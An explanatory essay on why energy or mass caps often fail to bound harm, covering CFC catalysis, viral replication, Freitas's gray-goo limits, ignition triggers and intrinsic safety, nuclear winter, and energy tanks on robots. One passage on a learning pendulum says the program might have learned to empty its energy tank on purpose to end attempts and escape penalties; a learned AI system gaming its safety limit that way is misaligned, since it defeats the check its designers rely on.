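A conserved quantity caps harm over time only if harm uses it up. If a poison harms a person only when they absorb at least m grams, and none of it passes from one person to another, M grams can harm at most M/m people. A hammer containing a kilogram of steel can break any number of windows, because the blows do not use up the steel.

Chlorine in the stratosphere is the best-known case where this condition fails. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up unharmed until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine atoms. One cycle of reactions then runs as follows:

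Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone in the first reaction and gives it up in the second. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules, leaving the chlorine free to start again. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a single chlorine atom can typically destroy thousands of ozone molecules at middle and low latitudes before it reacts with some other gas, which interrupts the cycle but does not remove the chlorine permanently. Over its whole stay in the stratosphere, one atom can destroy "many thousands" of ozone molecules (NOAA, *20 Questions*, 2010).

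Anyone who assumed that chlorine is used up when it destroys ozone would have concluded that CFCs were almost harmless. A kilogram of CFC-11 contains enough chlorine to destroy about one kilogram of ozone if each atom reacts once. CFC production peaked at about a million tonnes a year, and the ozone layer contains roughly 3 billion tonnes of ozone, so at that rate a year's production could have destroyed about 0.03 per cent of it. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* likewise says that CFCs would probably pose very little threat if each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule. With 10,000 reactions per atom, a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys about 10 tonnes of ozone.

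Ozone itself is used up, and this gives a valid cap: the chlorine cannot destroy more ozone than there is. But that limit is the entire ozone layer, which is the loss a safety specification would be trying to prevent. A tighter cap on a catalyst has to include time:

harm ≤ N × k × t

Here N is the amount of catalyst, k is the most harm one unit can do per second, and t is how long it stays active. An inventory gives N, but k and t depend on chemical and weather conditions that the inventory total leaves out. For example, near the poles in late winter and early spring, much more of the chlorine is in its reactive form, and ozone loss is severe.

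### A few kilograms of virus

The amount of a catalyst stays the same, but something that copies itself takes mass from its surroundings, so its starting amount is almost no guide to how much there could be later.

*The total number and mass of SARS-CoV-2 virions* (Sender, Bar-On and colleagues, 2021) estimates the total mass of the virus that causes Covid-19 in all infected people at one time. Studies of infected monkeys had found 1 million to 100 million viral genomes per gram of lung. Human lungs weigh about a kilogram, which suggests that a person carries 1 billion to 100 billion virus particles at the peak of infection. Together these weigh 1 to 100 micrograms, less than a poppy seed. Some people carry far more than most, which raises the average. About 1 to 10 million people were near their peak at any one time, so the virus in everyone infected worldwide weighed between 100 grams and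 10 kilograms.

As with a signal, the mass of a virus has almost no bearing on the harm it can do. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A safety specification that allowed ten kilograms of the virus, because that is a small amount of most poisons, would have allowed all of those deaths. The first infected person probably carried no more than a tenth of a milligram.

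The virus multiplied without breaking any conservation law. Its particles form inside the cells they infect, and Sender and colleagues calculate that those in a single infected cell make up about a tenth of the cell's mass. The body clears the particles within hours and the cells replace them, so the total produced over the pandemic is much larger than the amount at any one moment. Assuming 0.5 to 5 billion infections, Sender and colleagues put this total at 1 to 100 tonnes. A sound mass cap would have to include everything the virus could turn into copies. That is the bodies of everyone it could infect, which together weigh hundreds of millions of tonnes.

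Copying also changes the value of a filter. In the radioactive powder example, a filter that let through one part in a thousand cut the release a thousandfold. If something doubles every day outside the building, the same filter only delays the outcome by about ten days, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. The filter would help much more if it stopped every copy, or if so few got out that they died before reproducing.

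### What does limit a replicator

A replicator still needs material and energy, so there is a limit on how many copies it can make. In the notation of chemical reactions, a replicator R that turns one unit of food F into a copy of itself is

R + F → 2R

The total R + F never changes, so a sealed flask that starts with one R and a million F can never contain more than 1,000,001 R, however fast they multiply. The food therefore sets the limit, and a designer can control it by keeping the flask sealed. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes soon exhaust their nutrients. If nothing ran out, they would outweigh the Earth in about two days. A virus runs short of susceptible hosts. If each case would infect three others in a population with no immunity, new cases start to fall once about two-thirds of people are immune.

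In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, used such limits to study how quickly microscopic machines built mostly of carbon could turn all living things into copies of themselves. This scenario is often called "gray goo". Nobody has built such a machine. Freitas considered one made of 70 million atoms that would take about 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited food and energy everywhere, a single one could convert the biosphere in about two hours.

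The first limit is carbon. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it, which Freitas takes as enough for roughly that mass of machines. Other elements, such as sulphur, may run out sooner. The designs he examined were at least 3.65 per cent sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he uses to represent living matter, is about 0.2 per cent. By these figures, the biosphere has enough sulphur for only about a quarter as many machines. The machines could get more from soil and rock, though this would slow them down, and a designer might find a way to use less. Machines that consumed only rock would get hardly any usable energy from it.

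Distance is a weaker limit. Machines released from one place would take about a month to spread around the world on the wind, but only about six hours if released from 10,000 evenly spaced places.

Freitas found that waste heat was the most restrictive limit. He assumed that the machines would give off 100 megajoules per kilogram, or about 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and in his simple model a surface 4 °C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. At that rate the heat would take about 20 months to escape. Faster machines would make the planet hotter. If they worked so fast that the surface reached 100 °C, the final doubling would take about 12 days, but the water in the biomass they consume would start to boil.

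The estimate of 20 months looks too long by Freitas's own figures. He calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumes. If the machines also used sunlight, that would add no further heat to his model, which already counts all the sunlight that reaches the ground as heat. If living matter were the only other source of energy, the extra heat could escape in about four months.

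The assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram is also open to question. In a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney objected that the figure comes from designs that nobody had tried to make energy-efficient. Green plants need only about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. In one of Freitas's scenarios, the machines let the average temperature rise to 27 °C and finish consuming the biosphere in seven months. Finney pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram they would take about three weeks. He also thought it absurd to suppose that the machines would go slowly to keep the temperature down, since people would notice them anyway.

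The radiation law in this argument is about as certain as conservation of energy, but the energy needed per kilogram is an engineering estimate. DOE's formula similarly multiplies a firm first factor by several less certain ones. An adversary would have good reason to reduce the energy needed, and the theoretical minimum that Freitas quotes is 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of what he assumes.

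Freitas concluded that the heat would give enough warning for a defence. Finney doubted this because the proposed defence included machines that would inspect nearly every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, which would require far more advanced technology than the attackers'. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) agreed with Finney. Robert Bradbury (2000) replied that existing sensors could already detect very small hot spots. Detection is only part of the problem, however, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, maintains that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

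Some limits take effect only after the damage has occurred. Freitas also considered solar-powered machines that float in the air and copy themselves using its gases. They could not keep multiplying exponentially once they blocked all the sunlight, because any more machines would be in shade. Sunlight would therefore cap the number of active machines, but only after they had darkened the ground. He calculated that machines about half a micrometre across would block all the light after two days, going from 1 per cent to all of it in about three and a half hours.

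## Triggers: small inputs that release other stores

In 1842 the German physician Robert Mayer published one of the first statements of the conservation of energy. He argued that a cause equals its effect, so motion that turns into heat survives as an equal quantity of heat. In an English translation on the website Cosmovisions, he writes that a cause that has produced its full effect "has in that very act ceased to be". In 1876 Mayer wrote a short essay about causes that work differently. A spark can set off a thimbleful of oxyhydrogen gas (a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen) or a roomful, and the strength of the spark does not affect the size of the explosion. Mayer called this *Auslösung*, or release.

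The sociologist Gerhard Wagner discusses the essay in *Zyklos 2*, edited by Endreß, Lichtblau and Moebius (2015). Mayer considered release consistent with his earlier principle because "cause" means something different in the two cases. The energy of the explosion was already in the gas, and the spark only starts the process. He thought that nerves set off muscles in the same way, and he gave arson and boulders rolled onto railway lines as examples of people using release to do harm. He wrote that if anyone could blow up the planet like a vessel full of dynamite, there would always be enough people willing to die doing it.

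A trigger is a small input that releases a much larger store of energy already present elsewhere. A cap on an agent's own energy does not cap the damage from stores that the agent sets off. An arsonist needs only one match whether the target is a garden shed or a warehouse full of ammonium nitrate, so the energy the arsonist has to supply does not rise with the harm.

### Gain

The gain of a trigger is the energy the store releases divided by the energy the trigger needs. Engineers can measure both, although Mayer concluded that release was not a subject for mathematics because trigger and effect have no fixed ratio.

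For a flammable gas, the trigger energy is the minimum ignition energy, the energy of the weakest spark that can light the mixture. The test method from the standards body ASTM (2021) defines it at the concentration of fuel in air that is easiest to ignite. The spark has to heat a small ball of gas until burning produces heat faster than the cold gas around it takes heat away. With a weaker spark, the flame goes out almost at once. LA-602 compared the same two rates to examine whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

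The ignition energies in this table come from About Mechanics' *What Is Minimum Ignition Energy*. The third column gives the heat released by burning a cubic metre of gas-air mixture that contains just enough air to burn all the gas.

| Gas | Minimum ignition energy | Energy in 1 m³ of mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 0.3 mJ | 3.5 MJ | 12 billion |
| Ethylene | 0.08 mJ | 3.8 MJ | 47 billion |
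| Hydrogen | 0.017 mJ | 3.5 MJ | 200 billion |
| Acetylene | 0.017 mJ | 4.1 MJ | 240 billion |

The static shock a driver may feel when putting a key in the ignition carries about 5 millijoules, according to JJS Tech's *Minimum Ignition Energy*, nearly 17 times the energy needed to ignite methane. The sealed device with 50 kilojoules could supply about 170 million sparks strong enough to ignite methane.

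The gain also depends on how much gas there is. For a litre of the methane mixture it is 12 million, and for a hall of 1,000 cubic metres it is 12 trillion. A designer therefore cannot look up a standard gain and multiply the agent's budget by it. A sound cap has to add the stores themselves:

energy released ≤ B + S₁ + S₂ + …

Here B is the agent's own budget and each S is a store the agent could set off. The designer may leave out a store if triggering it would take more energy than is available. LA-602 in effect did this for atmospheric nitrogen, since the Trinity bomb had far too little energy to heat enough air.

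One store can trigger another, so the designer has to repeat the check after adding each store to the total. Suppose a device holds 1 millijoule and sits in a 50-cubic-metre room full of methane and air. A pressurised tank next door would take a megajoule to break open. The device could not break the tank by itself, but it could light the gas, which would release about 170 megajoules. The designer therefore has to include the tank in the total, along with anything the burst tank could set off.

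### Equipment that cannot light the gas

In an oil refinery or a coal mine, engineers often cannot remove the flammable gas, but they still need sensors, telephones and valves. They can instead limit the trigger by using intrinsically safe equipment, which has so little electrical energy available at any point that no spark from it can ignite the gas.

The main international standard is IEC 60079-11, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. India adopted the 2006 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2008). The standard covers equipment whose circuits are "incapable of causing an explosion" in the surrounding atmosphere. The designer first chooses a gas group. Group I is for mines, where methane is the danger, and group IIC includes hydrogen and acetylene, which are the easiest to ignite. For each group, the standard lists the highest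 short-circuit current and capacitance that a circuit may have at each voltage.

A spark can draw energy from three sources, and limits on voltage, current, capacitance and inductance keep all of them small:

- A capacitance C charged to a voltage V holds ½CV² joules, which it can release when two wires touch. At 24 volts, one microfarad holds 0.29 millijoules. This is just under the minimum for methane but 17 times the minimum for hydrogen.
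- An inductance L, such as a coil, holds ½LI² joules when it carries a current I, and can release them when a wire breaks. A coil of 10 millihenries carrying 0.1 amperes holds 0.05 millijoules, which is a sixth of what methane needs and three times what hydrogen needs.
- The power supply adds energy while the spark lasts. A 24-volt supply with a resistor that limits its current to 0.1 amperes can put at most 0.6 watts into a spark, so it would need at least half a millisecond to deliver 0.3 millijoules.

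Together these set an energy budget for only a single spark. An instrument running at 0.6 watts would use 2,160 joules in an hour, about 7 million times the energy that ignites methane. This is safe as long as the heat escapes without making any surface hot enough to ignite the gas, so iTeh Standards' *Explosive atmospheres*, a summary of the standard, lists limits on heat as well as on sparks.

The formulas ignore details such as how much heat the contacts absorb, so the standard also provides for a direct test, in which tungsten wires scrape across a cadmium disc in a chamber of explosive gas, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit. Ignition is partly random, and assessors generally require a safety factor of 1.5 on the current or voltage, which amounts to 2.25 on the energy in a coil or capacitor. Equipment at the highest level of protection must stay safe with two separate faults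 at once. The 2023 edition, which India published as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres Part 11* (2024), clarifies that an assessor may not assume a semiconductor will work just because it rarely fails. Similarly, a safety proof against an adversary may not dismiss an arrangement just because it is unlikely.

A circuit's connections to outside equipment need as much care as the circuit itself. A sensor in a fuel tank may be harmless by itself but connected by cable to a room full of high-voltage equipment. The standard therefore also covers equipment outside the dangerous area if the circuit's safety depends on it. In 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. American investigators could not establish the source of ignition with certainty, but they thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank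 that let excessive voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring.

Intrinsic safety works because engineers have measured the threshold, know which gas is present and need to consider only triggers that deliver energy. If somebody blends hydrogen into a methane supply, the old threshold may be too high. Engineers have traditionally treated mixtures with less than 30 per cent hydrogen as ordinary fuels, and the Energy Institute's *Predictions of minimum spark ignition energy and quenching distances* (2002) used simulated flames to examine whether that limit is valid. Extra oxygen matters even more, because methane in pure oxygen ignites with roughly a hundredth of the energy it needs in air.

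Some triggers supply almost no energy. Finely divided platinum can light a jet of hydrogen at room temperature, because it speeds up the reaction on its surface until the metal glows. No limit on voltage or current would prevent this. The 2023 edition includes the heat of the reaction in the assessment of catalytic gas sensors, and no longer covers the protection of catalytic elements in the hydrogen group. A message that opens a gas valve is another trigger whose effect doesn't depend on its energy.

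### Smoke and sunlight

Great harm can also come from diverting a natural flow of energy, such as sunlight, rather than from releasing stored energy. The floating machines that Freitas imagined would do this by shading the ground. The most studied example is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how nuclear explosions can cool the Earth's surface. The explosions start fires, and if the fires are intense enough, they carry soot into the stratosphere. Soot lower down soon settles or falls with rain, but in the stratosphere it can remain for years, reducing the sunlight that reaches the ground. The land cools quickly, while the oceans cool more slowly and may stay cold for decades after the soot has gone.

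In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, and found that sunlight at the ground fell by up to 15 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. The bombs would release about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. Over the whole surface of the Earth, 15 watts per square metre comes to 7.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, so at the peak the ground would lose more energy every second than all the bombs had released. After a year at that rate, the loss would be nearly 40 million times the energy of the explosions.

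Adding the fuel in the cities to the energy budget would not help much. If about 2 per cent of the fuel's mass becomes soot, producing 5 million tonnes of soot would take 250 million tonnes of fuel, which would release roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ joules. The soot would block that much solar energy in about nine minutes.

Scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated the fires from the same kind of war in more detail. They found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to last and that any long-term cooling would be slight. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated area contained much less fuel than a dense city.

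The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not link its four scenarios, which range from one detonation to 2,000 warheads, to particular outcomes. It listed uncertainties at every step. Modern buildings may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and a blast wave can put out some fires while starting others. Nobody knows how much soot rain would remove. The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, and Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the committee advised focusing less on extreme cases.

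This dispute matters a great deal for the harm but hardly affects the comparison of energies. If the dimming were only a hundredth of Robock's figure and lasted a month, the lost sunlight would still be about 30,000 times the energy of the explosions, although few people might notice any effect. The energy total alone is not enough to tell this outcome from a famine, because the harm depends on how crops respond. Firstpost's *What happens if nuclear war strikes* describes a simulation of maize over ten years under six amounts of soot, which required modeling daily weather, soil chemistry and the extra ultraviolet light that damage to the ozone layer would let through.

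The smoke blocks sunlight rather than releasing it, so the ratio of lost sunlight to explosive energy is not strictly a gain. Much of the blocked sunlight warms the smoke instead of the ground. The harm comes from missing energy, as in frostbite, so it would not appear even in a complete list of the energy stores an agent could set off.

### Boiling the oceans

An energy threshold works much better for the extreme harm of sterilising a planet. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017) asked in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* what it would take to kill every living thing on an Earth-like planet. They chose tardigrades as the test because these microscopic animals can survive a few minutes at 150 °C and radiation doses thousands of times higher than a person can. Tardigrades at the bottom of the sea would be safe from nearly anything that happened on the surface. Radiation strong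 enough to kill them there would first boil the water above, so Sloan and colleagues treated heating the oceans as the least demanding way to sterilise the planet.

The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, and heating each kilogram by 1 °C takes 4,184 joules. Heating all of it by 100 °C therefore takes about 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam would take more than five times that amount in additional energy. This assumes that all the energy goes into the water and spreads evenly. A real event would waste much of it and so require more energy, which means that using this figure as a threshold errs on the side of caution.

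Very few events come close to this threshold. An asteroid would have to weigh at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and Sloan and colleagues count only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets that heavy. A supernova would have to be about 30 times closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun. The threshold is sound for anything that kills by heating the oceans directly, and a designer could use it to rule out sterilisation by that route for a machine with a smaller energy budget.

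That threshold is a poor guide to what people could survive. The asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs and about three-quarters of all species released about 4 × 10²³ joules, less than a thousandth of the threshold. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) also distinguishes threats to life as a whole from threats to advanced life. Gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant stellar explosions or collisions, could destroy much of the ozone layer and expose life on land to the Sun's ultraviolet light. Astrophysicists often treat 100 kilojoules per square metre as dangerous. Over the side of the Earth facing the burst, that comes to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ joules, some 40 million times less than it takes to heat the oceans.

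Nobody knows how much energy it would take to end civilisation, but a nuclear war gives a rough idea. In 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each. Those warheads would release about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules. The ocean threshold is about 300 million times higher. A safety specification that allowed anything below that threshold would permit such a war many times over, even if critics of nuclear winter are right that it would not cause famine on that scale.

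Sloan and colleagues point out that a smaller event might act as a trigger by evaporating part of the ocean and starting a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps heat and the heat evaporates more water. They estimate that this could lower the threshold about a hundredfold. Most of the energy would then come from the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and normally radiates nearly all of it back into space. If it somehow kept all of that heat, the oceans would warm by 100 °C in about 150 years, with no further energy from the trigger.

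### Where to draw the boundary

The designer of a cap has to decide which stores and flows lie inside the boundary. The table starts with the sealed device and widens the boundary step by step.

| What the boundary encloses | Approximate budget | Harm it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 50 kJ | An explosion of gas in the room |
| The device and a 50 m³ room full of methane and air | 170 MJ | A flood from a dam up the valley |
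| The whole valley, with a cubic kilometre of water held 100 metres up | 10¹⁵ J | Failed harvests from blocked sunlight |
| The Earth and a year of sunlight, without nuclear stores | 10³¹ J | Harm from nuclear reactions |

The first budget is small enough to be useful, but it limits only what the device does with its own energy. The last budget is nearly all heat in the Earth's interior, enough to warm the oceans by 100 °C about 20,000 times. A cap of that size does not rule out any harm that people worry about. Proposals to limit AI systems by their energy use face the same choice.

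Engineers can sometimes use a boundary between these extremes by keeping particular stores out of reach. They can ventilate the room so that gas never builds up, or fit the dam with gates that open only by hand. For a store they cannot remove, they can measure the trigger energy and keep the device's energy below it, as they do in a refinery. Each step needs its own evidence and covers only a store that somebody has thought of, and in 1937 even a careful chemist would not have thought of the nuclear energy of uranium.

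## Energy budgets built into robots

A robot arm that runs on mains electricity has no useful energy cap of its own, because it keeps drawing energy for as long as it runs. At 300 watts it takes in more than a million joules an hour, and a blow of about two joules to the chest is enough to hurt. Since the mid-2000s, robot engineers have used software that meters the energy the motors put into the arm and cuts the motors off when a small allowance, called an energy tank, runs out. If the meter works, the limit holds whatever the controller does, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands.

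### Passivity and available storage

The theory behind energy tanks starts from passivity. A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy that comes in from outside. Engineers measure this supply at a port, a place where the system exchanges energy with its surroundings. At a robot's hand, the power flowing in is the force u on the hand multiplied by the hand's velocity y. The robot is passive if

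V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ u(s)·y(s) ds

for every possible force and every time t, where V is its stored energy and cannot be negative. Friction makes the left side smaller than the right.

A mass on a real spring is passive, but a motor imitating a spring may not be. Suppose the software pulls the hand towards a target like a spring with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. Somebody pushes the hand 3 centimetres away from the target, putting in 0.135 joules. If the software then raises the stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand releases 0.45 joules as it springs back, which is 0.315 joules more than the person put in. They could repeat this as often as they liked. The extra energy comes from the mains supply, which a meter at the hand would not measure.

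In *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022) explain that a passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, including one nobody has modelled. If a robot is not passive, there is some passive object that would make the pair unstable. The robot's hand might, for example, hammer on a table harder and harder.

In 1972 the control theorist Jan Willems defined a system's available storage, the most energy that any input can draw out through the port:

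S(x) = sup ( −∫₀ᵗ u(s)·y(s) ds )

The system starts in state x, and "sup" stands for the highest value over all forces and all times t, or the limit those values approach. Willems proved that a system is passive exactly when S is finite for every state. He also showed that S is never larger than a stored energy V that satisfies the passivity inequality, so any such V is an upper limit on the energy that can come out, though it may be higher than S. For example, a 2-kilogram mass moving at 1 metre per second has 1 joule available. If the mass contains a spinning flywheel that stores another 100 joules but isn't connected to the port, V may be 101 joules while S is still 1 joule.

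### How an energy tank works

The tank itself is only a number in the software, T, measured in joules. The real energy still comes from the mains. For a motor that pushes in one direction, the software repeats four steps, many times a second:

1. The controller, which can be any program at all, requests a force w.
2. The software measures the arm's velocity v and calculates w·v, the power that this force would put into the arm.
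3. The motor applies the force, and the software subtracts the energy from the tank. When the motor is braking the arm, w·v is negative and the tank gains energy.
4. If the tank has fallen below a small reserve and would fall further, the software sets the force to zero.

Every joule that the motor adds to the arm comes out of the tank. The sum of the arm's energy H and the tank's energy T can therefore rise only by the energy that enters through the port, so the arm and tank together are passive for any choice of w. This is the same budget as in the proof about the sealed device, a starting stock plus a metered inflow, except that the designer can choose the starting stock.

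Califano and colleagues work through the case of a mass m, initially at rest, that a constant force F pushes without friction. After t seconds its speed is Ft/m and its kinetic energy is F²t²/2m. A tank that started with T₀ joules then holds

T = T₀ − F²t²/2m

and is empty at t = √(2mT₀)/F. With a mass of 2 kilograms, a force of 10 newtons and 4 joules in the tank, this takes 0.4 seconds, and the mass is moving at 2 metres per second when the force stops. A force of 20 newtons would empty the tank in 0.2 seconds, but the mass would again reach 2 metres per second. The top speed is √(2T₀/m) for every controller.

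In the formal version, the tank's energy is T = ½x², where x is its state. The equations divide by x, so they fail when the tank is empty. An earlier proposal was to avoid this by using T = eˣ, which is positive for every finite x. Califano and colleagues show that this does not help. In their example, x would go to minus infinity exactly when the ordinary tank runs out, because the energy in the tank depends only on what the mass has used. The cut-off rule is therefore necessary with either formula.

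### Passive but dangerous

Califano and colleagues object to treating passivity as a kind of safety, as robot engineers often do. A tank that starts with 50 kilojoules also makes the 2-kilogram mass passive, but it would let the mass reach 224 metres per second. If the budget is far larger than the robot ever uses, the cut-off never operates and the robot behaves exactly as it would without a tank. The designer can still prove that the system is passive, but can conclude almost nothing from this about what happens to a person standing nearby.

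A tank can also empty very fast. A force of 1,000 newtons would use up the 4 joules in 4 milliseconds, an average of 1,000 watts. As with explosives, limiting the total energy does not limit how fast it is released. A simple tank also refills when the robot brakes. Braking a 10-kilogram crate as it is lowered by one metre adds 98 joules, which the robot could then release in a single sudden movement.

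Some tasks cannot work with a fixed energy budget. Walking, for example, needs a continual supply of energy, so a supervising program must top up the tank. A supervisor that added 4 joules every minute would allow 5,760 joules a day. The proof of passivity holds between top-ups, and the daily total depends on the supervisor's rule. Califano and colleagues also describe designs in which engineers add a safety protocol that destroys passivity, then use a tank to restore it. They ask why a control action that is already safe should need to be made passive.

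### Power limits, task budgets and refill rules

One response is to limit power as well as energy. Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects*, do this for a flying robot that pushes a cart of unknown mass. They identify three energy flows in the controller that could break passivity and add a "valve" to scale each one down. Their tank refills with energy that the controller's damping removes, up to a maximum. Limiting both energy and power is difficult. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, review the methods and describe a recent tank design that can enforce a tight upper limit on one of the two, but not on both at once.

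Another response is to fit the budget to the task. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, estimate the task energy, the smallest starting budget that lets the robot finish without emptying the tank. They run the controller 100 times without a tank and use roughly the highest consumption as the starting budget. If the tank then runs out, something unusual has probably happened. They tested this on a simulated arm, already trained by others to open a door, while an outside force disturbed it. The tank capped the arm's energy use at the allowance, whereas there was no limit without it. The method didn't require retraining the arm or knowing how its network worked.

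Their refill rule is the strictest possible, because the tank never gains energy from braking. The budget therefore limits the total energy the motors can put in during the task. A robot that spends 2 joules each time it starts moving could start only twice with a 4-joule tank, however it braked in between.

Zanella, Palli and colleagues also used an energy tank to limit a simulated pendulum while it learned to balance upright. It learned more slowly than a pendulum without a tank, because each attempt ended early when the energy ran out, but it became just as accurate and used less energy. During training, the pendulum without a tank sometimes used almost 50 times as much. The rewards could not be negative, because the program might then have learned to empty the tank on purpose to end the attempt and stop the penalties.

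A task budget is limited as a safety measure because it has to allow all the energy the task needs. Lifting a 2-kilogram part by one metre takes about 20 joules, so a tank that supplies the lift has to hold at least that much. If the robot delivered the same 20 joules in a blow, it could injure someone.

### Tanks around learned policies

Two experiments from 2025 used energy tanks to limit policies that robots had learned by trial and error. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm had to find its way through a maze by touch alone. The policy chose small movements and set the stiffness of the imitation spring between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. Some policies were trained without an energy limit. For others, an attempt ended if the robot exceeded a budget, set between 4 and 10 joules, and for some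 of these it also ended if the robot used energy too quickly.

In simulation, the policy trained without energy limits finished the maze in every test when its energy use was not checked. When Zhang and colleagues tested it against limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts, it consistently broke the power limit. They then added a filter between the policy and the motors to enforce both limits, and the same policy finished the maze again without exceeding either. Without a filter, even a policy trained on a 4-joule budget sometimes exceeded it. With the filter, policies trained with energy limits used less energy than the one trained without them, and the policy trained on 4 joules used the least.

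Zhang and colleagues ran each of four policies three times on a real arm with the filter on. The three policies that had learned with energy limits completed all nine runs. The fourth failed once because it pressed too hard at a turn. Three runs per policy are too few to rank them, but the failure shows that a policy can press too hard even while the filter is working. A hand that presses on a wall without moving does no work, so an energy meter hardly registers the force.

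The filter also differs from the tank that Califano and colleagues describe in that it doesn't cut off the motors when the budget runs out. It only stops the policy from making the imitation spring any stiffer. The policy can still move the target, and the spring then pulls the arm toward it, so the 6 joules do not cap all the work the arm can do.

In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) compared two policies for choosing a robot's movements in simulated box-pushing, each with and without an energy tank. One policy adjusted a whole smooth trajectory using probabilistic movement primitives (ProMP), while the other chose a new velocity at every step. The trajectory policy with a tank had a high success rate and the lowest peaks in power, and the step-by-step policy without a tank was the least stable.

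They then tested the policies in a real maze a metre long, with bends and slopes, after training them only in straight corridors. The smooth policy succeeded in 89% of runs and the step-by-step policy in 60%. High-end contact force was 8.5 newtons for the smooth policy and 11.2 for the step-by-step one. Both policies had tanks this time, so the comparison is evidence for smooth trajectories but cannot show what the tank contributed.

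In Huang and colleagues' measurements, power exceeded the limit 2.3% of the time for the smooth policy and 3.1% for the other, although they conclude that the tank reliably enforced the power budget. A likely reason is that the tank calculates power from the force the software commands, while the measurements use the force at the wrist, and the two forces can differ when the tool sticks and slips. They do not state how many joules the tank held, so readers cannot compare that budget with what a person could withstand.

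### How much energy a person can take

The usual reference for contact between people and robots is ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016. It gives a maximum force for each region of the body and treats the flesh there as a spring of stiffness k. A spring under a force F stores

E = F²/2k

so each force limit implies an energy limit. The table uses the forces and stiffnesses listed by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard doubles the permitted force, which quadruples the energy, except on the skull, forehead and face.

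| Body region | Force limit, sustained | Stiffness | Energy, sustained contact | Energy, brief blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.03 J | 0.03 J |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.13 J | 0.52 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 0.39 J | 1.6 J |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 0.61 J | 2.4 J |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35 N/mm | 0.63 J | 2.5 J |

These limits mark the onset of pain, according to Fraunhofer IFF's *head toe biomechanical thresholds protect robot operators against injuries*, and injury generally occurs above them. Some come from tests on volunteers and others from unverified values in the literature. The 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, includes the contact limits unchanged. It no longer calls robots themselves collaborative, only particular uses of them, because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be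 harmful with a blade.

The 6-joule budget in the maze experiment is nearly four times the limit for a brief blow to the chest and more than 200 times the limit for the face. Zhang and colleagues chose that budget for a maze with nobody in it. A budget that works well for a task can be far too high to be safe for a person who gets in the way.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, set the budget from the standard instead. In their simulation, the tank started with 5 joules. While a person's chest was the part nearest the arm, the software kept 3.4 joules in reserve, leaving a budget of 1.6. When the shoulders became nearest, it lowered the reserve to 2.5 joules, which raised the budget to 2.5. If somebody pushes the arm, the software subtracts the energy of the push from the tank. Once the tank is down to its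 reserve, the software brakes the arm instead. Benzi and colleagues prove that this keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the limit.

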